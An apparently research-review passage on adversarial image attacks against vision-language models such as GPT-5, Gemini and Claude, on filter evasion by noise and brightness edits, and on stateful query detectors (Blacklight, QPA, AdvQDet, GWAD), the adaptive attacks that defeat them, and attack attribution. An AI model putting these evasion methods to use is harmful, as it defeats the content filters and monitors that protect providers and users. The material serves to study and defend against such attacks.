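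The two VISTA attacks, which the paper introduces, first find the parts of the image that matter most. They cover part of the image with a grey patch and send a model three questions about the result, doing this for 40 patches in total. One more question about the uncovered image brings the total to 121 queries. VISTA-Victim sends these queries to the target model, which costs about $0.15 per image for GPT-5 and $0.21 for each of the other two. VISTA-Proxy sends them to a free model on the attacker's own computer.

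Querying the target helped little. VISTA-Victim beat VISTA-Proxy by only four to six points, which could be chance with 100 pairs per model. This fits TransferBench's finding that an ensemble attack gains little or nothing from querying the target.

Query attacks may still work on these models despite AttackVLM's poor result. AttackVLM refined images made with a single substitute model, and such images succeeded on at most 4% of pairs when transferred without queries. A query attack that started from M-Attack's images would have succeeded on 96% of the pairs for GPT-5 before making any queries.

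The high success rates also depend on a lenient threshold, under which descriptions counted as a match if their similarity was at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.7, VISTA-Victim's success rates fell to 45% on GPT-5, 40% on Gemini and 11% on Claude. The 0.3 threshold is defensible, since human judges agreed with the resulting classifications on 94% of 300 images from VISTA-Proxy. But in many of the successes at that threshold, the description probably conveys only the general subject of the target image.

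Reducing the perturbation budget lowered the attack's success rate more for Claude than for the other models. At 8/255, VISTA-Victim succeeded on 82% of pairs for GPT-5, 46% for Gemini and 5% for Claude.

JPEG compression gave almost no protection in this study. On 50 images, VISTA's success rate against GPT-5 was 94% without processing and 90% to 96% after compression. Averaging neighbouring pixels lowered it to 56%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered images by hand through the companies' websites and report 92% success. VISTA-Proxy averaged 79% in the main test, so the uploaded images may have been more effective than average.

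### Do real attackers use these methods?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, argue that real attackers use simpler methods. Li and colleagues' study of content filters supports this view. They tried five ordinary edits, including adding noise, changing the brightness and removing the colour, and at least one of these edits got nearly every image past the filters. Random black and white dots on about 10% of the pixels got every pornographic test image past the filters of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Three other attacks were more elaborate, first locating the person or face in the picture, and their success rates ranged from 8% to 100%, depending on the filter.

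This comparison favours the simple edits, because the researchers increased the noise and brightness until the attack worked. Large brightness changes badly damaged the pictures, but someone evading a filter may accept that if people can still recognize the content.

Some attackers wouldn't need to edit their images. Microsoft's filter recognized only 54 of 100 unaltered pornographic images, and Google's recognized only 30 of 100 unaltered violent ones. At Microsoft's rate, someone with three pornographic images would have had an 84% chance of getting at least one past the filter. These figures are from 2019, and the filters have probably changed since.

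Simple edits are much less useful to an attacker who needs a specific wrong answer. Random noise might hide a dog from a classifier, but it is very unlikely to make the model describe the dog as a set of sewing tools, as one of VISTA's altered images did. Cost is also a weaker reason to avoid gradient-based attacks than it was in 2018. M-Attack takes about a minute of computing per image and sends the target no queries while building the perturbation, so an attacker with the right software can try it almost for free.

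Researchers carried out all the attacks in this section, so the success rates show what is possible but don't measure how often criminals use such methods. Providers could estimate that better by checking how many of the harmful images that got past their filters contain computed perturbations.

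## Detecting an attack from its sequence of queries

A provider that hosts a model receives every query an attacker sends, so it can look for attacks in progress. Many detectors don't use this query history and instead test each image separately for statistical differences from ordinary images. The frequency detector that caught Square Attack's images but missed ECLIPSE's worked this way.

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that many single-image detectors failed under adaptive attack. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) wrote that judging single inputs had proven difficult and proposed examining the sequence of queries instead. A stateful detector stores past queries and searches them for the pattern of an attack. Most query attacks produce such a pattern because they send hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one image.

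### Measuring detection

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses two measures. The attack detection rate is the share of attacks in which the detector flags at least one query before the attack succeeds. Query coverage is the share of an attack's queries that the detector flags. Suppose an attack sends 1,000 queries and the detector flags 30 of them, starting with the ninth. The detector has caught the attack early, but its coverage is only 3%. If the provider only rejects flagged queries, the attacker still receives 970 answers.

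Coverage matters less if the provider closes an account at the first alarm. Chen and colleagues therefore count how many times the detector catches an attack before it succeeds, which is also the number of new accounts the attacker has to open. Other papers report the number of queries until the first detection, or the attack's success rate with the detector running. All of these measures need to be read together with the false positive rate, the share of harmless queries that the detector flags.

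### Distance to stored queries

The detector by Chen and colleagues keeps a separate history for each user. For each new query, it finds the k most similar stored queries, averages their distances from the new one, and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. With k = 3 and distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, for example, the average is 0.6, which would raise an alarm if the threshold were 1.0. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that submitting the whole training set in random order would raise alarms on 0.1% of the images.

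Comparing pixels directly would work badly, because shifting or rotating a picture slightly changes most of its pixel values. It would also require the provider to store its customers' images. The detector instead uses a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each image into a short list of numbers. Training minimises

‖e_i − e_p‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e_j − e_n‖²)

where e_i and e_p are the codes of two versions of the same image, and e_j and e_n are the codes of two different images. The first term pulls versions of one image together. The second pushes different images apart until their codes are at least m from each other.

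With k = 50, the published setting, the detector can't flag anything before query 51. It also clears the user's history after each alarm, so it can flag at most about one query in 51, or 2%. This probably explains why Li and colleagues measured coverage below 2% for this detector. Attackers who carried on after each alarm still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

### Hashed fingerprints

Blacklight, the detector by Li and colleagues, compares each query with those of all users, so opening new accounts doesn't give the attacker a fresh start. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe how it computes an image's fingerprint:

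1. Sort the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide.
2. Slide a window over the binned values, 20 values long for small images and 50 for ImageNet.
3. Apply SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, to the contents of each window.
4. Keep 50 of the resulting hashes.

A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the input produces a completely different string. Blacklight therefore bins the values before hashing them. Values of 120 and 128 fall into the same bin, so a window in which every value stays in its bin keeps its hash. Blacklight flags a new query that shares enough hashes with a stored one. Looking up hashes in a table takes about the same time however many queries the provider has stored.

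Li and colleagues report that Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries and the Boundary Attack within 40 on average. Blacklight's coverage exceeded 90% for every attack except the Boundary Attack.

### Provenance graphs

Blacklight compares queries in pairs. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces QPA, a detector that examines whole groups of queries. QPA represents each query as a point in a graph and measures the similarity of two images by the share of hashes they have in common. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is too low. An attack's queries gradually form a large connected group, while 84% of harmless queries in one test had no links.

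QPA scores each group by adding up the similarities of its links. Suppose an attack produces 200 links with a similarity of 0.3 each, and two harmless photographs of the same building share one link of 0.9. QPA scores the attack 60 and the photographs 0.9, whereas a detector that looks for the most similar pair would flag the photographs and miss the attack. A statistical test then picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a small neural network uses their shape to remove false alarms. Removing this network raised the average false positive rate from 0% to 5.3%.

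Li and colleagues compared QPA with Blacklight and PIHA, a 2023 detector that hashes broad patterns of hue. Attack queries made up 1% of the stream. Each cell gives the coverage on ImageNet, followed by the mean number of queries until the first detection:

| Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 98%, 2.0 | 98%, 2.0 | 99%, 17.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 95%, 6.2 | 95%, 5.7 | 98%, 17.7 |
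| Boundary Attack | 3%, 9.4 | 35%, 2.0 | 99%, 18.6 |
| SurFree | 5%, 7.7 | 6%, 6.1 | 99%, 18.4 |

SurFree is a label-only attack from 2021 that doesn't estimate a gradient. False positive rates on ImageNet were at most 0.14% for Blacklight, 0.10% for PIHA and 0.06% for QPA.

QPA's coverage is much more even, but its first detection comes later because it ignores groups of 15 or fewer queries. Li and colleagues consider the delay harmless because attacks typically need hundreds or thousands of queries. Attacks do need that many on average, but at least half of Square Attack's successes against VGG-16 under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 took a single query. The QPA tests used the ℓ2 version of Square Attack, which averaged 346 queries on ImageNet.

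### Tuned image embeddings

*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) returned to comparing single queries but used a better encoder. Its starting point was the image half of CLIP, which turns an image into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. For training, the researchers made two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it, and then made an adversarial example of each version. The training pulls the embeddings of versions of the same image together and pushes the embeddings of different images apart.

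AdvQDet flags a query if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of any stored query exceeds 0.90, or 0.95 for datasets of small images. It then returns the stored answer to the matching query, so the attacker learns nothing new.

Across seven attacks and five datasets, AdvQDet detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. Blacklight detected 49% and 50%, and PIHA 32% and 39%. No attack succeeded against AdvQDet in these tests. In a separate test where the attacker had full access to the encoder, AdvQDet still raised an alarm within the first five queries, but Wang and colleagues call it only moderately robust in that case.

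Detection times from separate papers are hard to compare. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Blacklight took an average of 238 queries to detect the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, compared with 9.4 in the QPA paper, probably because the two groups configured the attack differently.

### The angle between successive changes

The detectors described so far all compare images. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, CVPR 2025) presents GWAD, which instead compares the changes from one query to the next. For three successive queries x₁, x₂ and x₃, it computes the cosine of the angle between x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. A negative cosine means that the second change partly or wholly reverses the first.

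Attacks that send random probes produce characteristic values, which the supplement to *Mind the Gap* derives from two properties of random directions. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be independent lists of d random numbers from the standard normal distribution. If d is large, then:

- the product of each list with itself, u·u, is close to d;
- the product of two different lists, such as u₁·u₂, is close to zero compared with d.

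For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, and the product of two different lists is typically only about 55 in either direction.

HopSkipJump places independent probes around a boundary point b, so three successive queries are b + σu₁, b + σu₂ and b + σu₃. The two changes are σ(u₂ − u₁) and σ(u₃ − u₂). Their product is

σ²(u₂·u₃ − u₂·u₂ − u₁·u₃ + u₁·u₂) ≈ −σ²d

Each change has a squared length of about 2σ²d, so the cosine is about −σ²d / (2σ²d) = −0.5, an angle of 120°. The cosine is negative because the first change adds u₂ and the second subtracts it.

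NES sends its probes in opposite pairs: x + σu₁, x − σu₁, x + σu₂ and so on. The first change is −2σu₁ and the second is σ(u₁ + u₂). Their product is about −2σ²d, and their lengths are about 2σ√d and σ√(2d). The cosine is therefore

−2σ²d / (2√2 · σ²d) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

which is an angle of 135°. The next three queries give the same value, because the order of the two kinds of change is simply reversed.

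Harmless queries can also average about −0.5, so the average alone is not enough to identify HopSkipJump. In a sequence of three unrelated photographs, the middle one enters both successive changes with opposite signs, and harmless CIFAR-10 queries averaged −0.494. But the cosines for harmless queries vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.39, because photographs differ in contrast and often resemble one another. The cosines for HopSkipJump's probes stay within a few hundredths of −0.5, so a detector can recognize them by their narrow spread. The average alone would be enough to distinguish NES.

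GWAD therefore collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram and passes it to a small neural network, which detects attacks and can also suggest which one is running. Park and colleagues report that it flagged at least 99.4% of the histograms from each of six attacks. Shorter histories worked almost as well for detection. With 16 queries, GWAD detected 100% of HopSkipJump's activity and 99.4% of SignFlip's. The test did not measure false positives at each length.

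Because the cosine depends on the order of the queries, a service with many customers has to separate their queries into streams before computing it. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* proposes sorting queries by similarity and reports over 99% accuracy with two attacks running in parallel, though a busy service might have thousands of streams at once.

### Storage and search time

Wang and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 1 million users who send 100 queries each. Storing 512 numbers for each of the 100 million queries takes about 191 GB at normal precision and 95 GB at half precision. A Blacklight fingerprint contains 50 hashes of 32 bytes, so the same number of queries would take about 149 GB. GWAD takes much less because it needs to store only the last two images and 256 cosines for each stream.

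Searching the embeddings is harder than storing them. Wang and colleagues compared one embedding with a million others in 2.6 milliseconds at half precision. The storage estimate assumes 100 million embeddings, and searching all of them at the same speed would take about a quarter of a second per query. Approximate search methods are faster but may miss some matches.

QPA keeps only the 20 most suspicious groups in memory and moves the rest to disk. It took 14.5 milliseconds per query on ImageNet. Its storage still grows with every query, so Li and colleagues erase everything after 24 hours. The Blacklight paper likewise suggests clearing the system's records every day or two.

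### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

Lowering the similarity needed for an alarm catches more attack queries but also more harmless ones. Hooda and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically, starting with a simple model. In its one-dimensional version, an image is a single number, and the detector flags a query if it rounds to the same whole number as an earlier one. Each harmless image lies near a different whole number. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to such an image. The detection rate then satisfies

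detection rate ≤ 1 − P(|noise| > 0.5) · (1 − false positive rate)

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limits are:

| β | Chance that the noise exceeds 0.5 | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 95.5% |
| 0.5 | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 61.7% | 38.4% |

Accepting a false positive rate of 5% raises the last limit only to 41.4%. In this model, the spread of the attacker's probes matters more than the threshold.

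The formula is of little use for real images. For an image with d values, the theorem raises the chance in the middle column to the power d, so the limit is practically 100% for any realistic image. A second theorem covers a broad class of detectors, but its limit drops below 50% only if the noise is longer than the average distance between two unrelated images.

Experiments by Hooda and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested the fingerprints of Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million harmless images. Every gain in detection increased the false positive rate, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker's probes spread out. But wider probes also produced gradient estimates that raised the model's error less.

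### When almost every query is harmless

A false positive rate that looks low in a paper can still overwhelm a provider with false alarms. Suppose that 10 queries in a million come from an attack and that the detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It will flag about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless queries. Even if it catches all 10 attack queries, only about 1% of its alarms will be correct.

The share of genuine alarms depends on how common attacks are. If attack queries make up a share p of the stream, and the detector has coverage c and a false positive rate f, that share is

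c·p / (c·p + f·(1 − p))

QPA averaged 96% coverage and a false positive rate of 0.04%. A detector with these rates would produce the following alarms per million queries:

| Attack queries | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,600 | 396 | 96% |
| 10 | about 10 | 400 | 2.3% |

The first row matches the 1% share of attack queries in the QPA tests. In the second case, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.001% for half of the alarms to be genuine. Most published tests are too small to confirm a rate that low. GWAD raised no false alarms on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, but a detector with a false positive rate of 0.01%, ten times too high, would also raise none in more than a third of such tests.

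The damage also depends on what the provider does after an alarm. If a detector flags 0.1% of harmless queries at random, a customer who sends 100 images has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. Closing accounts at the first alarm would therefore drive away many customers. Waiting for a third alarm reduces the chance to about 0.015%, but this assumes that false alarms are independent. They are not when a customer sends many similar pictures, as the tests by Park and colleagues show:

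| Harmless images | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs in random order | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Infrared pictures from the air | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% |
| Heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

PIHA does not work on the infrared images because they have no hue. In a separate test on video by Li and colleagues, QPA did much better than Blacklight and PIHA. It flagged 0.23% of frames from YouTube videos, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA.

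### Attacks with too few queries to detect

A transfer attack may send the target a single image, which leaves no sequence to examine. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest combining their detector with adversarial training on examples from several other models. This limit is more serious today than in 2019. BASES, an attack that adjusts an ensemble of substitute models, averaged between 1.8 and 3.0 queries, while AdvQDet needed 2.7 queries on average to detect an attack. Stateful detection is therefore most useful against attackers who have no good substitute model.

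### Results under adaptive attack

The early detectors appeared robust when their designers tested them against adaptive attacks. In 2023, Feng, Hooda and colleagues published a stronger adaptive attack, OARS, which raised success rates against stateful detectors from near 0% to near 100%. When Li and colleagues ran OARS on four datasets for the QPA paper, its success rate averaged 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. Both detectors had completely stopped the ordinary versions of the same attacks.

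GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet all came later, and their designers reported that OARS rarely or never succeeded against them. In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested all three again. The table compares the designers' results under OARS with the highest success rates in the new evaluation, which used ℓ∞ budgets:

| Detector and dataset | Designers' result | New result, ε = 0.05 | New result, up to ε = 0.09 |
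|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD, CIFAR-10 | 0% to 5% | 99.8% | not tested |
| QPA, ImageNet | 0% | 67.5% | 96.0% |
| AdvQDet, ImageNet | 0% | 39.0% | 75.5% |

The results for QPA and AdvQDet count an image as fooled if any of several runs succeeded. They are based on 200 images, so the 39.0% figure has a margin of error of about seven points.

The 99.8% figure (99.4% in the paper's text) overstates how badly GWAD failed by its original standard. Park and colleagues had limited the ℓ2 length of the change to a tenth of the image's own length, and only 14.9% of the images also met that limit. With a smaller ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, 63.7% did. The 63.7% figure is the fairer test of the original claim and still contradicts it.

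AdvQDet resisted best, and its designers' main weakness was an omission. They had not measured how often it flags harmless images. Ali and colleagues counted how often an image of a traffic sign set off an alarm by resembling an image of a different sign:

| Sign | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |

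The designers recommend 0.95 for traffic signs, which is the second column. Even at that setting, AdvQDet flagged almost three quarters of the 80 signs. Each of these alarms could also cause a wrong answer, because AdvQDet responds with the stored label of the image it matched. A driver-assistance system might then receive "30" as the label for an "80" speed-limit sign.

Flagging most of an attack's queries did not guarantee protection either. In a single run, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded against QPA on 32.5% of images, although QPA flagged 98.1% of the attack's queries. Many of these successes probably came before QPA had enough queries to act on. Under an ℓ2 budget, the kind QPA's designers had mostly used, the same attack succeeded on only 1% of images.

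### A protocol for testing detectors

Ali and colleagues propose that every evaluation of a stateful detector should:

- measure how often the detector flags harmless images;
- include attacks with an ℓ∞ budget, because robustness under ℓ2 may not carry over;
- repeat each attack from new random starting points, since limited storage forces providers to clear their records;
- use several realistic perturbation budgets;
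- include an adaptive attack designed for the detector.

Each of the three detectors skipped at least one of these steps. The protocol would be stronger if it also fixed the share of attack queries in the stream and required harmless images that resemble one another, because both affect the results so much. It does not cover transfer attacks, and Ali and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested stateful detectors against them.

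They also found that randomly cropping and resizing each incoming image partly protects AdvQDet. The success rate of their strongest attack fell from 39.0% to 21.5% at ε = 0.05, and from 75.5% to 49.0% at ε = 0.09. AdvQDet also flagged more of the attack's queries, 68% instead of 53% at ε = 0.09.

An attacker can recover some of the lost success with more effort. In a single run at ε = 0.05, modifying the attack and using 5,000 queries instead of 700 raised the success rate from 11% to 17%. Cropping may also make the service worse for ordinary users. Because it removes part of every picture, it could make different images look more alike to the detector and harder for the classifier to label. A provider should measure false alarms and accuracy again before adopting it.

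## Identifying the attack method from its traces

After a suspected attack, a provider may want to know whether it was an attack, which algorithm and settings produced it, and who was responsible. The detectors in the previous section address only the first question. Researchers mostly use "attack attribution" to mean identifying the algorithm and its settings, which rarely identifies a person because anyone can download the common attacks as free software.

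Researchers have come closest to identifying the attacker when a company sells copies of its model. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, give each buyer a slightly different copy, so that an investigator can tell which copy an adversarial example came from. *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* does the same with a watermark. Both methods identify the copy but not the attacker, who may have stolen it from the buyer. Neither helps a provider whose customers all query the same hosted model.

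The US defence research agency DARPA has funded at least two of the studies below. According to DARPA's *RED* page, its Reverse Engineering of Deceptions programme aims to automatically identify attack "toolchains", the tools and processes behind an attack. When the programme launched, Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) reported that the programme would first develop the algorithms and then build databases of known toolchains.

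### What a provider could do with the answer

The right response depends on the attack. If the attacker is using confidence scores, the provider can stop returning them. That would achieve nothing against a label-only attack, where a limit on queries would be more useful. A transfer attack may need only one query, so the provider would have to change the model itself, for example by adversarial training. Knowing the perturbation budget would help the provider choose the ε to train for.

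An inference about the attack method may be useful even if it is partly wrong. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by what it believes about the model, which changes it can make and what it wants to achieve. The paper proves that, for linear models, an observed attack can't determine all three. For example, an attacker that raises one input value and leaves another alone may believe that the model ignores the second value, be unable to change that value, or want to affect an output that doesn't depend on it.

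In some experiments, the inferred attacker reproduced the observed attacks perfectly, even though its parameters were further from the true values than the initial guess. Defences built against inferred attackers still gained about 90% to 100% of the robustness that full knowledge of the attacker would have given. The experiments used linear and polynomial models, not image networks, and the defender had the original version of each altered input.

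### Evidence in the query log

GWAD, the detector that measures the angle between successive changes, can also name the attack. Park and colleagues trained its classifier on harmless queries and six attacks, then tested it on attacks against other networks. It was less reliable at naming attacks than at detecting them:

| Attack | Feedback used | Named correctly, ImageNet | Named correctly, CIFAR-10 |
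|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 100% | 100% |
| SimBA | scores | 100% | 5.6% |
| HopSkipJump | label | 90.7% | 98.1% |
| SignFlip | label | 93.7% | 99.3% |
| Boundary Attack | label | 88.2% | 99.5% |
| Sign-OPT | label | 62.5% | 98.3% |

Park and colleagues attribute the errors to attacks that produce similar angles. SimBA, for example, often produces cosines of 0, when it moves on to a new direction, and −1, when it reverses a failed step. SignFlip's cosines also cluster at these two values.

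This doesn't explain why GWAD always recognized SimBA on ImageNet but almost never on CIFAR-10, even though this version of the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10. The reason may be that the balance between the two values depends on how often a step succeeds against the target model. The classifier was 98.2% accurate on its CIFAR-10 validation data, but this did not guarantee that it would work on attacks against another network.

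Mistaking one attack for another could lead a provider to choose the wrong response. For example, Park and colleagues report confusion between SimBA and Sign-OPT, and hiding the model's scores would stop SimBA but have no effect on Sign-OPT.

### Evidence in the finished image

An investigator who has only the altered image can look for unusual pixel statistics. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) counted how often each pair of values occurs in neighbouring pixels. In a smooth patch of sky, neighbouring pixels usually have nearly equal values. If an attack raises one pixel's value by 3 and lowers its neighbour's by 3, the two differ by about 6, which is unusual for such a patch.

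A network trained on these counts separated original images, one-step attacks (FGSM) and many-step attacks (PGD) with a mean average precision of 0.978, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.808 when the network also had to identify which of two models the attacker had targeted. A network that took the pixels directly as input scored 0.907 on that task.

Estimating the settings was harder. The true number of PGD steps was 8, 12 or 16, and the best method had a root-mean-square error of 3.42 steps. Always guessing 12 would give a lower error, 3.27, if the three values were equally common, so the estimate was of no use. The estimates of step size were better than a constant guess.

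The perturbation itself is a much clearer clue than the altered image. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained classifiers to distinguish 17 classes: four attacks at four perturbation budgets each, plus an attack that adds a visible patch. An investigator usually lacks the original image and so can't compute the true perturbation. They therefore estimated it by compressing the altered image and subtracting the result:

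estimated perturbation = altered image − JPEG(altered image)

JPEG compression tends to remove the perturbation, so the difference contains much of it, along with some fine detail from the photograph. They also tried compressed sensing, which reconstructs the image from a random sample of its pixels:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% |
| JPEG estimate | 85.05% |
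| Compressed-sensing estimate | 55.39% |
| Altered image | 54.84% |

Small perturbations caused most of the errors. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four small, closely spaced budgets for one attack, accuracy fell to 72.11% with the JPEG estimate but was still 97.18% with the true perturbation. The study did not test whether a provider could recover the true perturbation from a query log, but this might be possible because an attacker may send the unaltered picture first to check its label.

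Identifying an attack's exact settings can require a very large number of classes. In *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2023) combined three attacks with five target models and identified the right pair for 97.90% of ImageNet images. (The paper's text gives 95.78%, but 97.90% matches its detailed results.) Adding 20 possible settings per attack raised the number of classes to 300 and lowered accuracy to 61.22%. Accuracy was 94.15% for FGSM, which moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, but 26.05% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimizes the perturbation. The smallest ε in the study was 10/255, above the common budget of 8/255, which probably made the task easier.

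### PRAT and its dataset

In *PRAT*, Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) built a larger collection for this task, the Adversarial Identification Dataset. It contains over 180,000 altered ImageNet pictures, made with 13 attacks on three networks. Their system reconstructs the original picture, then subtracts the reconstruction from the altered one to obtain a "signature" of the attack. A classifier uses the signature and the altered picture to identify the attack.

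The system identified the attack correctly for 80.14% of the images, compared with 73.20% for the same type of classifier without the signature. Attacks with larger perturbations were easier to identify. For FGSM, accuracy rose from 74.9% at ε = 2/255 to 94.5% at 16/255. The system mostly confused three gradient attacks that make very small changes: DeepFool, NewtonFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The traces depended partly on the target model. A system trained only on attacks against a ResNet-50 was 75.41% accurate on such attacks and 69.76% on attacks against an Inception-v3.

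Ambati and colleagues also grouped the attacks into three families: gradient-based, decision-based and universal. A universal attack uses one perturbation for many images. The system identified the family for 84.72% of the images, compared with 84.21% for a plain classifier, so the signature hardly helped. It is unclear what these figures measure, because three of the attacks are in one family in the paper's text and another in its summary table.

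### What a perturbation reveals about the model

A perturbation that follows a model's gradient depends on the model's weights, so it may also reveal what kind of model the attacker used. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this inference "model parsing" in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*. They trained 135 networks that differed in architecture, filter size, activation function (the non-linear step between layers) and the share of weights set to zero. They then trained a small network to predict these properties from attacks on them.

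The table gives the average accuracy for three of the properties, with the architecture fixed to ResNet-9. Each has three possible values, so guessing would be right 33% of the time:

| Attack | True perturbation | Estimated perturbation | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.6% | 82.6% | 53.4% |
| FGSM | 96.9% | 94.2% | 78.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.7% | 64.5% | 35.4% |
| ZO-signSGD | 84.9% | 61.2% | 42.5% |
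| NES | 83.3% | 58.9% | 40.8% |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 44.4% | 44.1% | 38.9% |

The perturbations from NES and ZO-signSGD contain only a noisy version of the gradient. Square Attack doesn't use the gradient, and even its true perturbations contain little information about the model.

In a transfer attack, model parsing reveals the properties of the attacker's substitute, not those of the target. Yao and colleagues found that attacks were hardest to trace when they transferred easily between the candidate models. For instance, networks that differed only in their number of zero weights were easy to attack with each other's adversarial examples and hard to tell apart. A successful transfer attack may therefore reveal little about the differences between its substitute and its target.

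They also used the result as a defence, by changing the target's properties to differ from the substitute's. Changing all three properties raised accuracy under the transfer attacks from 0% to 66.3% without lowering ordinary accuracy. The 0% baseline applies when the substitute has the same properties as the target, which few attackers could arrange. The experiment did not test an attacker who responds by switching to another substitute or using several with different activation functions.

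### Attacks missing from the training set

A classifier trained on a fixed list of attacks will label a new attack as one of those on the list. GWAD flagged all activity from QEBA and SurFree, two attacks absent from its training data, but it could only assign one of six attack names, none of which was correct. The method in Yan, Kim and Raich's *Forensics for Adversarial Machine Learning through Attack Mapping Identification* also selects from a list of candidate attacks.

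Identifying the family of an unknown attack is a more modest goal. Ambati and colleagues trained their system on some attacks and tested it on others, and it identified the right family 57.2% of the time. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, model parsing worked better on new attacks that resembled one in the training data, as NES resembles ZO-signSGD. Training on a mixture of attacks improved results on every new attack except Square Attack.

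Recent research on unknown sources has made more progress with AI image generators, where the problem is similar. *Face-trace* (2026) describes systems that reject an image if no known source gets a high enough score. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tested this idea with 17 known generators and 10 unseen ones, rejecting an image if the top class had only a small lead. The system scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that rewards both naming known sources and rejecting unknown ones. It did worst on modified versions of known generators, which it assigned to a closely related generator with high confidence.

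Attack classifiers would probably have the same difficulty, since many new attacks modify old ones. ARS-OPT, for instance, adds momentum to Sign-OPT. Mistaking one for the other would do little harm if the provider only wants to choose a defence, because both attacks rely only on the model's predicted labels. The mistake would matter more to an investigator trying to link several attacks to the same software.

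### Compressed images and mixed methods

Nicholson and Emanuele did not test attackers who try to disguise their method, or images that had already been compressed. Earlier compression could defeat their JPEG estimate, because compressing an image again at the same quality changes it very little, and the subtraction would leave almost nothing to classify. An attacker could compress the altered image deliberately, provided it still fooled the target afterwards.

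Combined attacks are hard to describe with a single name. Hybrid-Square runs a transfer attack and then Square Attack, so its images may contain both a perturbation from the substitute models' gradients and a pattern of squares. The model-parsing study treats AutoAttack, another combination, as one method.

Attackers can also hide a query attack among harmless queries. With ten harmless images for every attack query, GWAD's detection rate fell to almost zero, so it could not have identified the attack method either. Park and colleagues restored detection to over 99% by first filtering out images that did not resemble earlier ones, but they did not report how well GWAD identified attack methods with this filter.

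### Few of the datasets contain query attacks

The image-based studies contain few attacks that search for a perturbation by querying the target:

| Study | Attacks in total | Query attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Goebel and colleagues | 2 | none |
| Guo and colleagues | 3 | none |
| Nicholson and Emanuele | 5 | Square Attack |
| Ambati and colleagues | 13 | Boundary Attack |
| Yao and colleagues | 7 | NES, ZO-signSGD, Square Attack |

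The collection by Ambati and colleagues includes four other black-box methods, but these only add noise, blur the image or reduce its contrast. The system recognized them almost perfectly, which raised its average accuracy. Of all the methods, the Boundary Attack overlapped most with others. Newer detection research has a similar imbalance. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) tests seven attacks, and only Square Attack is purely black-box.

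This gap matters more to a website that receives only the finished picture than to a provider that keeps a query log, because the log can help identify a query attack. For transfer attacks, even the provider may have only the image as evidence. The datasets include FGSM and PGD, which many transfer attacks build on, but not newer methods such as OPS, which transferred far better in the tests described earlier. An investigator therefore can't assume that the published accuracies apply to the transfer attacks most likely to succeed.
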